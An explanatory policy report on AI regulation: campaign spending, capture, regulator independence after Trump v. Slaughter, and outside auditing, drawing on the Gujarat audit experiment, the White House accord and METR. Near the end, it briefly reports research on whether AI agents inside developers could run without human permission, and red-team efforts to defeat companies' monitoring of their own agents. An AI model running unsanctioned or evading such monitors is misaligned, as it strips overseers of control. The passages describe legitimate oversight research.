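The 2026 Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat shows how difficult it is to infer influence from spending. Alex Bores, a state legislator and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $8m against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19m supporting him, including over $13m from a group that Anthropic indirectly funds. These figures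 come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, about 35% to 39%. The side that spent more on AI failed. Leading the Future got the result it wanted but may not have caused it, because Lasher was already the favourite and had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who gave at least $10m. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by attracting press coverage and donations.

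The winner, Lasher, was not clearly an industry ally either. He said in his victory speech he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies involved.

Campaign spending can influence politicians who are not in the race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the spending would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid being the next target, no vote or filing will record it. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators in close races introduced fewer AI bills after the spending began.

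In this race, most of the AI money supported regulation, although an AI safety campaigner told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Some of the money supporting regulation also came from the industry, so the capture test applies to it too. A company that already tests its models carefully could gain from a rule that makes its rivals pay for the same tests. The rule might still be good for the public, which is why applying the test means examining the policy as well as who paid for the campaign.

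### Who brings evidence to regulators?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) found that companies' official submissions to regulators did not contain the most evidence. If companies controlled regulators through information, one might expect them to. The researchers examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

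For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Part of the gap may arise because businesses leave the legal argument to their trade associations and use their own comments to describe their products. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did. Many organisations of every kind cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

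The results make it less likely that companies overwhelm AI regulators with evidence through public comments, but they are much weaker evidence about companies' influence in general. A company's main advantage is its unpublished knowledge, such as the results of its own safety tests, which does not show up as a citation. Companies can also talk to officials in private. The researchers counted only comments on proposals that led to a government response and left out very short comments and mass campaigns.

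Citing more evidence does not guarantee influence either. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they discuss found that well-resourced businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. A university that supplies the best evidence may therefore have less influence than a company that supplies very little.

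### When influence helps the public

Regulators need some help from industry, because a rule written without it may demand something impossible or miss the real danger. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave useful advice mixed with points that served the company. Refusing to listen would have meant losing the useful advice, but an official who knew the subject well would have had a better chance of separating it from the self-serving points.

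Companies that oppose a rule can also attack it as capture. They may say that large AI developers support safety rules only to burden smaller competitors. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere when they serve the accuser's interests. They also cite research on Boston, where people who wanted to deregulate ride-hailing gained support by saying that the taxi industry had captured its regulator. In a country where people already suspect their officials, such a claim could be particularly effective, even if it is false.

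The accusation is sometimes right, because many compliance costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. A €2m risk assessment would take 20% of a company's annual revenue if it earns €10m, but only 0.02% if it earns €10bn. Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

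The risk is smaller for rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as California's duty to publish a risk assessment. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought it made little sense to worry about regulatory barriers when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars. The risk is greater for rules on companies that use AI, because a hospital or a small recruitment firm may have to comply without anything like a large developer's legal department.

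### What could prevent capture?

Most proposals are meant to make influence visible, reduce officials' reasons to please companies, or give the public a stronger voice. Birhane and colleagues cite the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which recommends open access to information, a wider range of participants, outside accountability and clear codes of conduct. The advice is sensible, but there is better evidence for some measures than for others.

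**Registers of meetings** let outsiders see who has access to officials. The EU's register made it possible to calculate that 77% of senior officials' meetings on AI were with industry. But a list of meetings doesn't show whether they changed any policy, and lobbyists can avoid the register by using dinners and other informal events. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another considered existing American disclosure laws effective because the authorities enforce them strictly. A register would be more useful in the test for capture if officials also published the documents companies gave them and their own drafts from before and after each meeting.

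**Cooling-off periods** stop officials, for a year or more after leaving office, from joining a company they regulated. This might help, because the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. A ban that covered only the firms an official had dealt with directly would therefore miss part of the problem.

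But the prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and found that those who later joined law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively. They may have wanted to show future employers their skill. Neither study tested a cooling-off period. Requiring one could also discourage AI specialists from working for the government, which already struggles to match private salaries. A short ban with pay for officials who decide individual cases would probably deter fewer recruits than a long ban for everybody.

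**Publicly funded advocates** address Stigler's problem directly by representing the many people who each have little at stake. Many American states have such an office for electricity customers, which can hire experts and argue against a utility when the regulator sets prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed utilities lower profits in states with a consumer advocate. States that created an advocate may also have been tougher on utilities for other reasons, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference.

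An AI advocate would have a harder job than an advocate for electricity customers, because everyone can understand a lower bill but people disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. The AI advocate would also need access to confidential safety tests and the right to challenge a regulator that ignored them. Without these powers, it could do little more than submit public comments.

**In-house expertise** would let officials check what companies tell them. The evidence for it comes mostly from failures where it was missing, such as the years when enforcers did not understand online housing advertisements. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study thought that technical advisers made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The advisers may have corrected unworkable ideas, or they may have brought the industry's outlook with them.

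It therefore matters who pays the experts. Companies have funded technical advisers in Congress, who give politicians knowledge they need but may also influence which questions they ask. A government with little money could at least start by paying a few specialists itself to check the claims on which a decision most depends.

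## Can a regulator be protected from the government of the day?

A government can steer a regulator more directly than any company can. It can dismiss the people in charge, cut their budget or tell them to drop a case. Laws can limit these powers, but the limits hold only if a court or another institution enforces them against the government.

### Why governments tie their own hands

Governments sometimes give up control so that people will believe their promises. In a classic 1989 study, the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast examined England before and after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and the Crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to almost £17m in 1697,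 while interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown could borrow more because it could no longer easily break its promises.

Later historians have questioned how much the new rules achieved. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for decades. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the state mainly when the Whigs, a party many lenders supported, controlled Parliament. If Stasavage is right, legal limits on a government depend on having people in office who want to keep those limits.

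In 1994 the economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines to learn why similar regulators succeed in one country and fail in another. A telephone company cannot move its cables once it has laid them, so a government may be tempted to force prices down afterwards. Investors who expect this won't pay for the cables. Levy and Spiller argued that investors need limits on what the regulator may decide, obstacles to changing those limits, and an institution that enforces both.

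In 1966 Jamaica created an American-style commission with wide discretion, but the country lacked the legal traditions that restrain such commissions in the United States. The commission held prices down, investment suffered, and the state took over the regulated company in 1975. Investment recovered in the late 1980s under a licence that guaranteed the company a rate of return. Britain could give its regulator more freedom because companies trusted the courts and could contest changes to their licences. A country with weaker institutions may therefore need a more rigid rule.

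The theory applies only partly to AI. The investors in Levy and Spiller's theory feared that the state would treat them too harshly, and they had good reason to sue if it did. But a developer will not sue a government for dropping a case against it, so courts are better at stopping a government from punishing companies for political reasons than at protecting the public when it is lenient for political reasons.

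Imperfect protection can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that the next government would drop the case stopped the rule from binding. If protection cut that chance to one in five, the developer's 20% chance of paying would fall only to 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, which is above the 13.3% needed. The rule binds as long as the developer thinks the chance of a dropped case is below one in three.

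### Five kinds of protection

| Protection | What it prevents | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | A new government replacing the whole leadership at once | It leaves seats empty or appoints loyalists when terms end |
| Dismissal only for cause | Firing a regulator over an unwelcome decision | It alleges misconduct or makes the job unbearable |
| Own budget | Starving the agency after it opens a case | It changes the funding law |
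| Published reasons | Dropping a case or altering a finding in secret | It orders the agency to stop publishing, or accepts vague reasons |
| Judicial review | Penalties without evidence or legal authority | It makes sure that no case begins, which leaves little to review |

These protections depend on one another. Fixed terms, for example, protect a board very little if the government can dismiss members at will. Suppose a board has five members and one term ends each year. A government that opposes all five has to wait until its third year to appoint a majority, but if it can dismiss members at will, it can do so in a day.

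An agency can fund itself by charging the companies it supervises, but it then depends on those companies. If a handful of AI developers paid most of the fees, the agency might hesitate to force one of them out of the market.

### Does legal independence work in practice?

Formal independence is the independence a statute guarantees a regulator, as distinct from how freely the regulator decides in practice. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi scored formal independence from 0 to 1, based on the terms on which an agency's head and board serve, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. In his comparison of 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, governments had given more formal independence to regulators of markets such as energy and telecommunications, where they needed to reassure investors. They had also done so where they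 risked losing office to opponents who might reverse their policies. Regulators had less formal independence in countries where many political bodies could already block a change in the law.

Gilardi's index measures only legal independence. In 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether regulators with stronger legal protection were also more independent in practice, and found that they were. They estimated legal independence with a statistical model that gave more weight to the provisions that best distinguished one agency from another, and used turnover among agency heads as a sign of political pressure. The rule of law and the number of political bodies able to block change also mattered, consistent with Levy and Spiller's account.

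Other results are less encouraging. Martino Maggetti studied 16 West European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. Ministers apparently take more care to appoint an ally when they cannot easily dismiss the regulator later.

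Evidence from central banks suggests that legal independence may not be enough to protect a regulator in a country with weak institutions. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the rate at which governments replaced central bank governors was a better guide to the bank's independence. Someone judging a new AI authority in such a country should probably look at how often its heads are dismissed before reading the statute. Even this measure can mislead, since a regulator who always obeys the minister may keep the job for years.

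### What the US Supreme Court decided

The United States protected the heads of many regulators from dismissal for most of the past century. One of these regulators was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law and has questioned AI companies about safety incidents. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, telling them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

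One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the limit on dismissal violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise it. The FTC exercises executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing companies. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

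The majority opinion leaves open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is different because it follows the tradition of the country's earliest national banks. *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, settled much of that question. The court voted five to four to stop Trump from firing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026). Governors still cannot be fired without cause, and Cook was entitled to a hearing and evidence. The exception rests on the history of central banking, so a new AI agency could hardly claim it.

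Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the 1935 decision, and that companies had planned around them. She also pointed out that other safeguards fail without protection from dismissal. The law allows no more than three FTC commissioners from one party, but a president can defeat its purpose by firing everyone from the other party. When the court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left.

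### What Congress could still build

If Congress created a federal AI regulator that could write rules, impose fines and sue developers, the president could dismiss its leaders at will. Congress could make the regulator less dependent on its leaders by writing its main duties into the statute, setting deadlines, requiring it to publish its test results and allowing courts to review its decisions. The duty to publish would remain law even if the president fired an official who insisted on publishing.

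Congress could also assign testing to a body that works for Congress. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and distinguished investigating and informing from the power to take companies to court. A possible model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and whose head the president cannot simply fire. A similar body for AI could examine models and report its findings, but it would need a legal right of access to see more than companies volunteered. A separate agency under the president would have to impose any penalty. The president could still refuse to act, but the public would already have seen the findings.

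It is uncertain how far this option extends, and it also faces a political difficulty. Congress gave independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases on the assumption that presidents would not control them. In his concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asks whether it would have done so otherwise. Legislators who distrust the president, or expect to distrust the next one, now have a reason to give an AI regulator narrower powers.

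The ruling concerns the federal government, so it doesn't give the president power to dismiss California's elected Attorney General, who enforces SB 53. A state can still create an AI regulator with protected leaders if its own constitution allows it, although Congress could override state AI laws.

### Civil servants and the AI testers

Protection for senior officials below agency heads is also shrinking. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (2026), which sets federal employment rules, completed a rule that makes it easier for the president to dismiss career staff in posts that influence policy. It justified the change by saying that supervisors have difficulty removing people who perform badly or deliberately obstruct presidential directives. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026) reports that the office estimates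 the rule may affect 50,000 people, about 2% of the federal workforce.

Employees cannot appeal against being moved into the new category, and if the government fires them, they cannot appeal to an independent body. The Office of Personnel Management says that the posts remain nonpartisan, but it leaves each agency to enforce its own bans on political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. An engineer who faced retaliation for reporting that a minister had suppressed a test result would therefore complain to the agency that the minister ran.

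The rule affects a post only after a presidential order moves it into the new category, and opponents have challenged the rule in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). *Slaughter* may reach further. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of its language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

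The US government's main AI testing body has had little protection from the government of the day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department and cannot order a company to do anything. The administration, which calls AI "super intelligence", has renamed it CAISSI. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, describes its mandate on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and looks for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad.

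The centre is also small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's British counterpart has more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding. Congress gave the centre $10m for 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, and a government technology fund added about $5m. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and $20m a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100m.

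In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In June the administration ordered the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask about reports of the order. The centre's web page shows that it released an assessment of a Chinese model ten days before the letter, so the order may have come later or may not have covered foreign models.

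In October the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under two presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November it had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

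Some people think reporting to the White House could help the centre, because a tester with access to the president may get more money and attention. According to Transformer, the centre tested one of Anthropic's models earlier in the year, days before the government restricted access, but presidential advisers and business leaders seem to have had far more influence on that decision. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could now soften or hide the centre's findings to please the industry. Both views could be right, because the arrangement could give the centre more influence over decisions while making it harder for the public to believe what it says.

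The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and perhaps easier to staff, but it would not prevent the president from directing it. A requirement to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days, with redactions only for security, would more directly protect public access to the findings.

### An AI Office inside the Commission

The EU's AI Office has real powers but no separate legal independence. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, whereas the AI Office is a department of the European Commission. The Commission has some protection, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments and no single government can dismiss them.

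But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms.

A competition case from September 2025 illustrates the risk. According to press reports, the European Commission postponed a fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. It announced the €2.95bn fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. American pressure apparently delayed the decision but did not prevent it. A less important case might have been dropped without anyone outside the Commission noticing.

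There is no clear evidence that trade threats have changed how the Commission enforces the AI Act. It sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic despite the threats. It also postponed the high-risk rules while Washington was pressing for weaker regulation, but the missing technical standards and lobbying by European companies are enough to explain the delay. Records of what the Commission's trade department said about individual AI cases would be better evidence of whether the threats affected enforcement.

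A separate European agency could not offer to drop an AI case in exchange for lower tariffs on cars. But it would still face pressure from governments whose exporters would suffer if it imposed a fine, and the EU's courts limit how much discretion the Commission can transfer to an agency. A simpler safeguard would be for the Commission to publish a timetable for each formal investigation and explain any delay. Trade officials could still intervene, but less easily in secret.

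### The case for political control

The strongest democratic objection to independence is that voters cannot remove a regulator they dislike. The majority in *Slaughter* argues that when the president controls an agency, people know whom to blame. It adds that agencies protected from the president still face political pressure, because they often become more dependent on Congress. The objection matters for AI because many decisions involve values as well as facts. Experts can help estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, but how much risk a country should accept is not a technical question.

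Sotomayor replies that the FTC was never beyond democratic control. The president chose its chair, influenced its budget and could remove a commissioner for misconduct, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. Elected legislators also wrote the laws it applies. A president who stops enforcing a statute that Congress has not repealed may be following the latest election while ignoring a law passed by an elected legislature. A reasonable compromise is to have politicians publicly set the acceptable level of risk, and to protect the officials who decide whether a particular company has stayed within it.

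Independence can also protect a captured regulator. Gorsuch recounts that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, joined the FTC in 1925. His main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and perhaps close ties to timber companies that the FTC had recently investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a commissioner more sympathetic to his programme, but the court ruled that he had no right to fire Humphrey. A government elected to clean up an AI regulator could likewise be unable to fire the people running it.

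Political control does not prevent capture, however, and may make it easier, because a company that wins over the president's advisers no longer has to persuade five commissioners with different terms and parties. Which danger is greater depends on whether the government or the agency is closer to the industry. Where both are close to it, who is appointed matters more than how hard they are to dismiss. Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve each appointment would force the governing party to find candidates whom some opponents accept, although the parties might divide the seats among themselves.

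### When a protected regulator misuses its power

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has strong formal protection and acted against AI companies earlier than most regulators. Parliament elects its four board members for seven years, and European law forbids outside interference in their work. On 15 January 2026 police searched its headquarters. According to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe* (2026), prosecutors were investigating the president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other members over alleged excessive spending and corruption. Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene".

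The affair began with reports by an Italian television programme. Il Sole 24 Ore (2025) reports that the authority's secretary general resigned in November 2025 amid claims about an internal search for the journalists' source. A board member said the secretary general had left because of a letter containing requests that violated privacy.

The most serious allegation is that members received airline benefits in return for reducing penalties or not imposing them. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) also discusses a case against Meta with a potential €44m fine. The authority drastically reduced the fine, which then lapsed, allegedly because of delays. L'Unione Sarda's *From the butcher to the hairdresser* says the case concerned Meta's smart glasses and reports an allegation that one member used an official car to visit a party's headquarters. A missed deadline can let a company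 escape a fine just as a bribe can, but it leaves much less evidence, and an overworked office can miss a deadline without any corruption.

One member, Guido Scorza, resigned. He denied responsibility but said that the authority needed credibility, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The board continued its work and presented its annual report to Parliament on 2 July 2026. Its term runs until 2027, according to ADVANT Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026). The accusations against its members come from prosecutors and journalists and have not been established in court.

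The case weakens the claim that independence guarantees good conduct, but it does not show that ministers would have behaved better. The board was still subject to criminal law despite its independence, and police could search its offices. But prosecutors usually arrive late, and because they look for crimes, they have no reason to investigate a regulator that is merely slow or careless.

A Verfassungsblog article proposes a European ombudsman who could investigate the finances and ethics of data protection authorities without reviewing their decisions on privacy. The authorities would also regularly review one another, including how often each let cases expire. A national AI regulator could adopt a version of this. Auditors could check its spending, and it could publish the deadline for every open case so that outsiders would notice when one was about to lapse.

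Such checks would also give politicians fewer excuses to attack the institution. *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy* (Pace, 2025) reports that during the scandal, opposition parties demanded that the whole board resign, while Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, suggested dissolving the authority. If an outside panel could remove individual members on published evidence, a government would find it harder to justify abolishing a regulator over the conduct of some members.

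## When can an outside auditor be believed?

An outside auditor usually works for the company it checks, and its next contract may depend on what it writes. This is a problem for a government that hopes people will believe a third-party audit because they widely distrust its regulator. An experiment with polluting factories in India measured how badly this conflict of interest can corrupt audits, and tested a set of changes that removed most of the false reports. AI companies are now hiring outside auditors but have adopted few of those changes.

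### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

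The rules looked strict. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, and an audit firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate. No firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories paid 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results. The pollution control board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board ignored the reports, but they lost the case.

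### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 they put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new terms for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
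- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Such a repeat measurement is a backcheck.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

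Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited factories still under the old terms. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because very low readings would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely, which puts their share of false readings at about 6%.

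In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The new terms therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report.

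Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but they also explain why each change probably depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. If factories choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win business even when someone checks their work. And an auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the cost of measuring. A government that adopted only the cheapest change should not expect an 80% improvement.

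Under the package, the audit fee was almost twice what factories had been paying, and the backchecks cost extra. About 30% of factories submitted no audit in the first year, and the new terms made no clear difference to that rate. Two years may be too short for factories to learn how to bribe the people doing the backchecks.

Researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money. A government office would have to do both without taking bribes over which auditor a factory gets. The board also punished factories fairly often once it had evidence against them. Otherwise, the reports might have become more truthful without the air getting any cleaner.

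### The auditor's incentive

The condition for deterring companies applies to auditors too. An auditor who thinks only about money will report honestly if the expected cost of getting caught is higher than the value of a lenient report.

Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $100,000 by filing a lenient report, and the report has a 20% chance of being backchecked. If a backcheck always exposes a false report, honesty pays only if getting caught costs the auditor more than $500,000. If only half of backchecks can prove that a report was false, the chance of getting caught falls to 10% and the cost has to exceed $1m.

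Few auditors could afford a fine that large, so the main threat is usually losing their licence. An auditor with six clients worth $100,000 each would then lose $600,000, which is more than it would gain by cheating. With only four such clients it would lose $400,000, and cheating would be profitable. This is a problem for AI, because an auditor that specialises in the most advanced models will have very few clients.

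If auditors are assigned at random and the client cannot dismiss them, a lenient report earns the auditor only whatever bribe the client offers. With a bribe of $20,000 and the same 20% chance of getting caught, the auditor is deterred if being caught would mean losing just over $100,000.

The effect extends beyond poor countries and pollution. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

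### The White House accord and the EU's rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to receive the reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The accord also does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

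The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against. A company might use that month to get the auditor's advice on its standards, but an auditor who helps write them has a reason to find them adequate later.

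The EU relies even more on what companies declare about their own models. The voluntary Code of Practice calls for companies to use independent evaluators, but it exempts those that search and cannot find a qualified one. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts, which is closer to the Gujarat reform because the regulator chooses them. But the Commission has to decide to use that power, whereas every factory in Gujarat knew it would be audited.

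The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with the accord and with a recent assessment of Anthropic by METR, the independent organisation that also advises the AI Office.

| | Gujarat, old terms | Gujarat, new terms | METR's assessment of Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic invited METR | The company |
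| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors | Presumably the company |
| What can the auditor see? | The factory and its emissions | The same | Internal data and staff | Not specified |
| Who repeats the test? | Nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody | Not specified |
| Who gets the report? | The factory and the regulator | The same | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | A committee of the company's board |

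### Choosing and paying the auditor

METR has removed the most obvious conflict of interest. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, according to its donation page. METR can afford to refuse work because it received about $71m in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*).

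But METR can assess a company only if the company gives it access. Companies also give it free use of the models it needs for its research. The need for access can therefore influence an unpaid evaluator much as a fee influences a paid one.

METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with the companies it audits affect its reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make such an operation hard to shut down. Each company had the right to withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its private information. METR says its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering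 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

Silent exits matter because the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave silently. If two of six companies leave after a bad private report, readers see four acceptable results and may conclude that the industry is in good shape. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this and take almost no effort, although some companies might then refuse to take part.

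METR has nevertheless published findings critical of companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and its questions too crude. Anthropic then gave METR more access, so criticism does not always end the relationship. That is encouraging evidence about one company, but a company with more to hide could choose a more lenient reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still decide who reviews them.

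A public body could choose the auditors without paying for the audits. It could charge each large developer a fee, pool the money and assign auditors from an approved list. New York could do the same for the bias audits of hiring software, which employers now commission themselves.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

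Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. So far, METR is the only evaluator at the highest level.

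Wide access is valuable partly because an auditor may not know in advance what to ask for. An evaluator who can test a model only through the public interface might find a dangerous ability, but could not tell whether staff had ignored a warning about it. In 2026, a METR employee twice spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both attempts uncovered new weaknesses, which the companies' own reports might never have mentioned.

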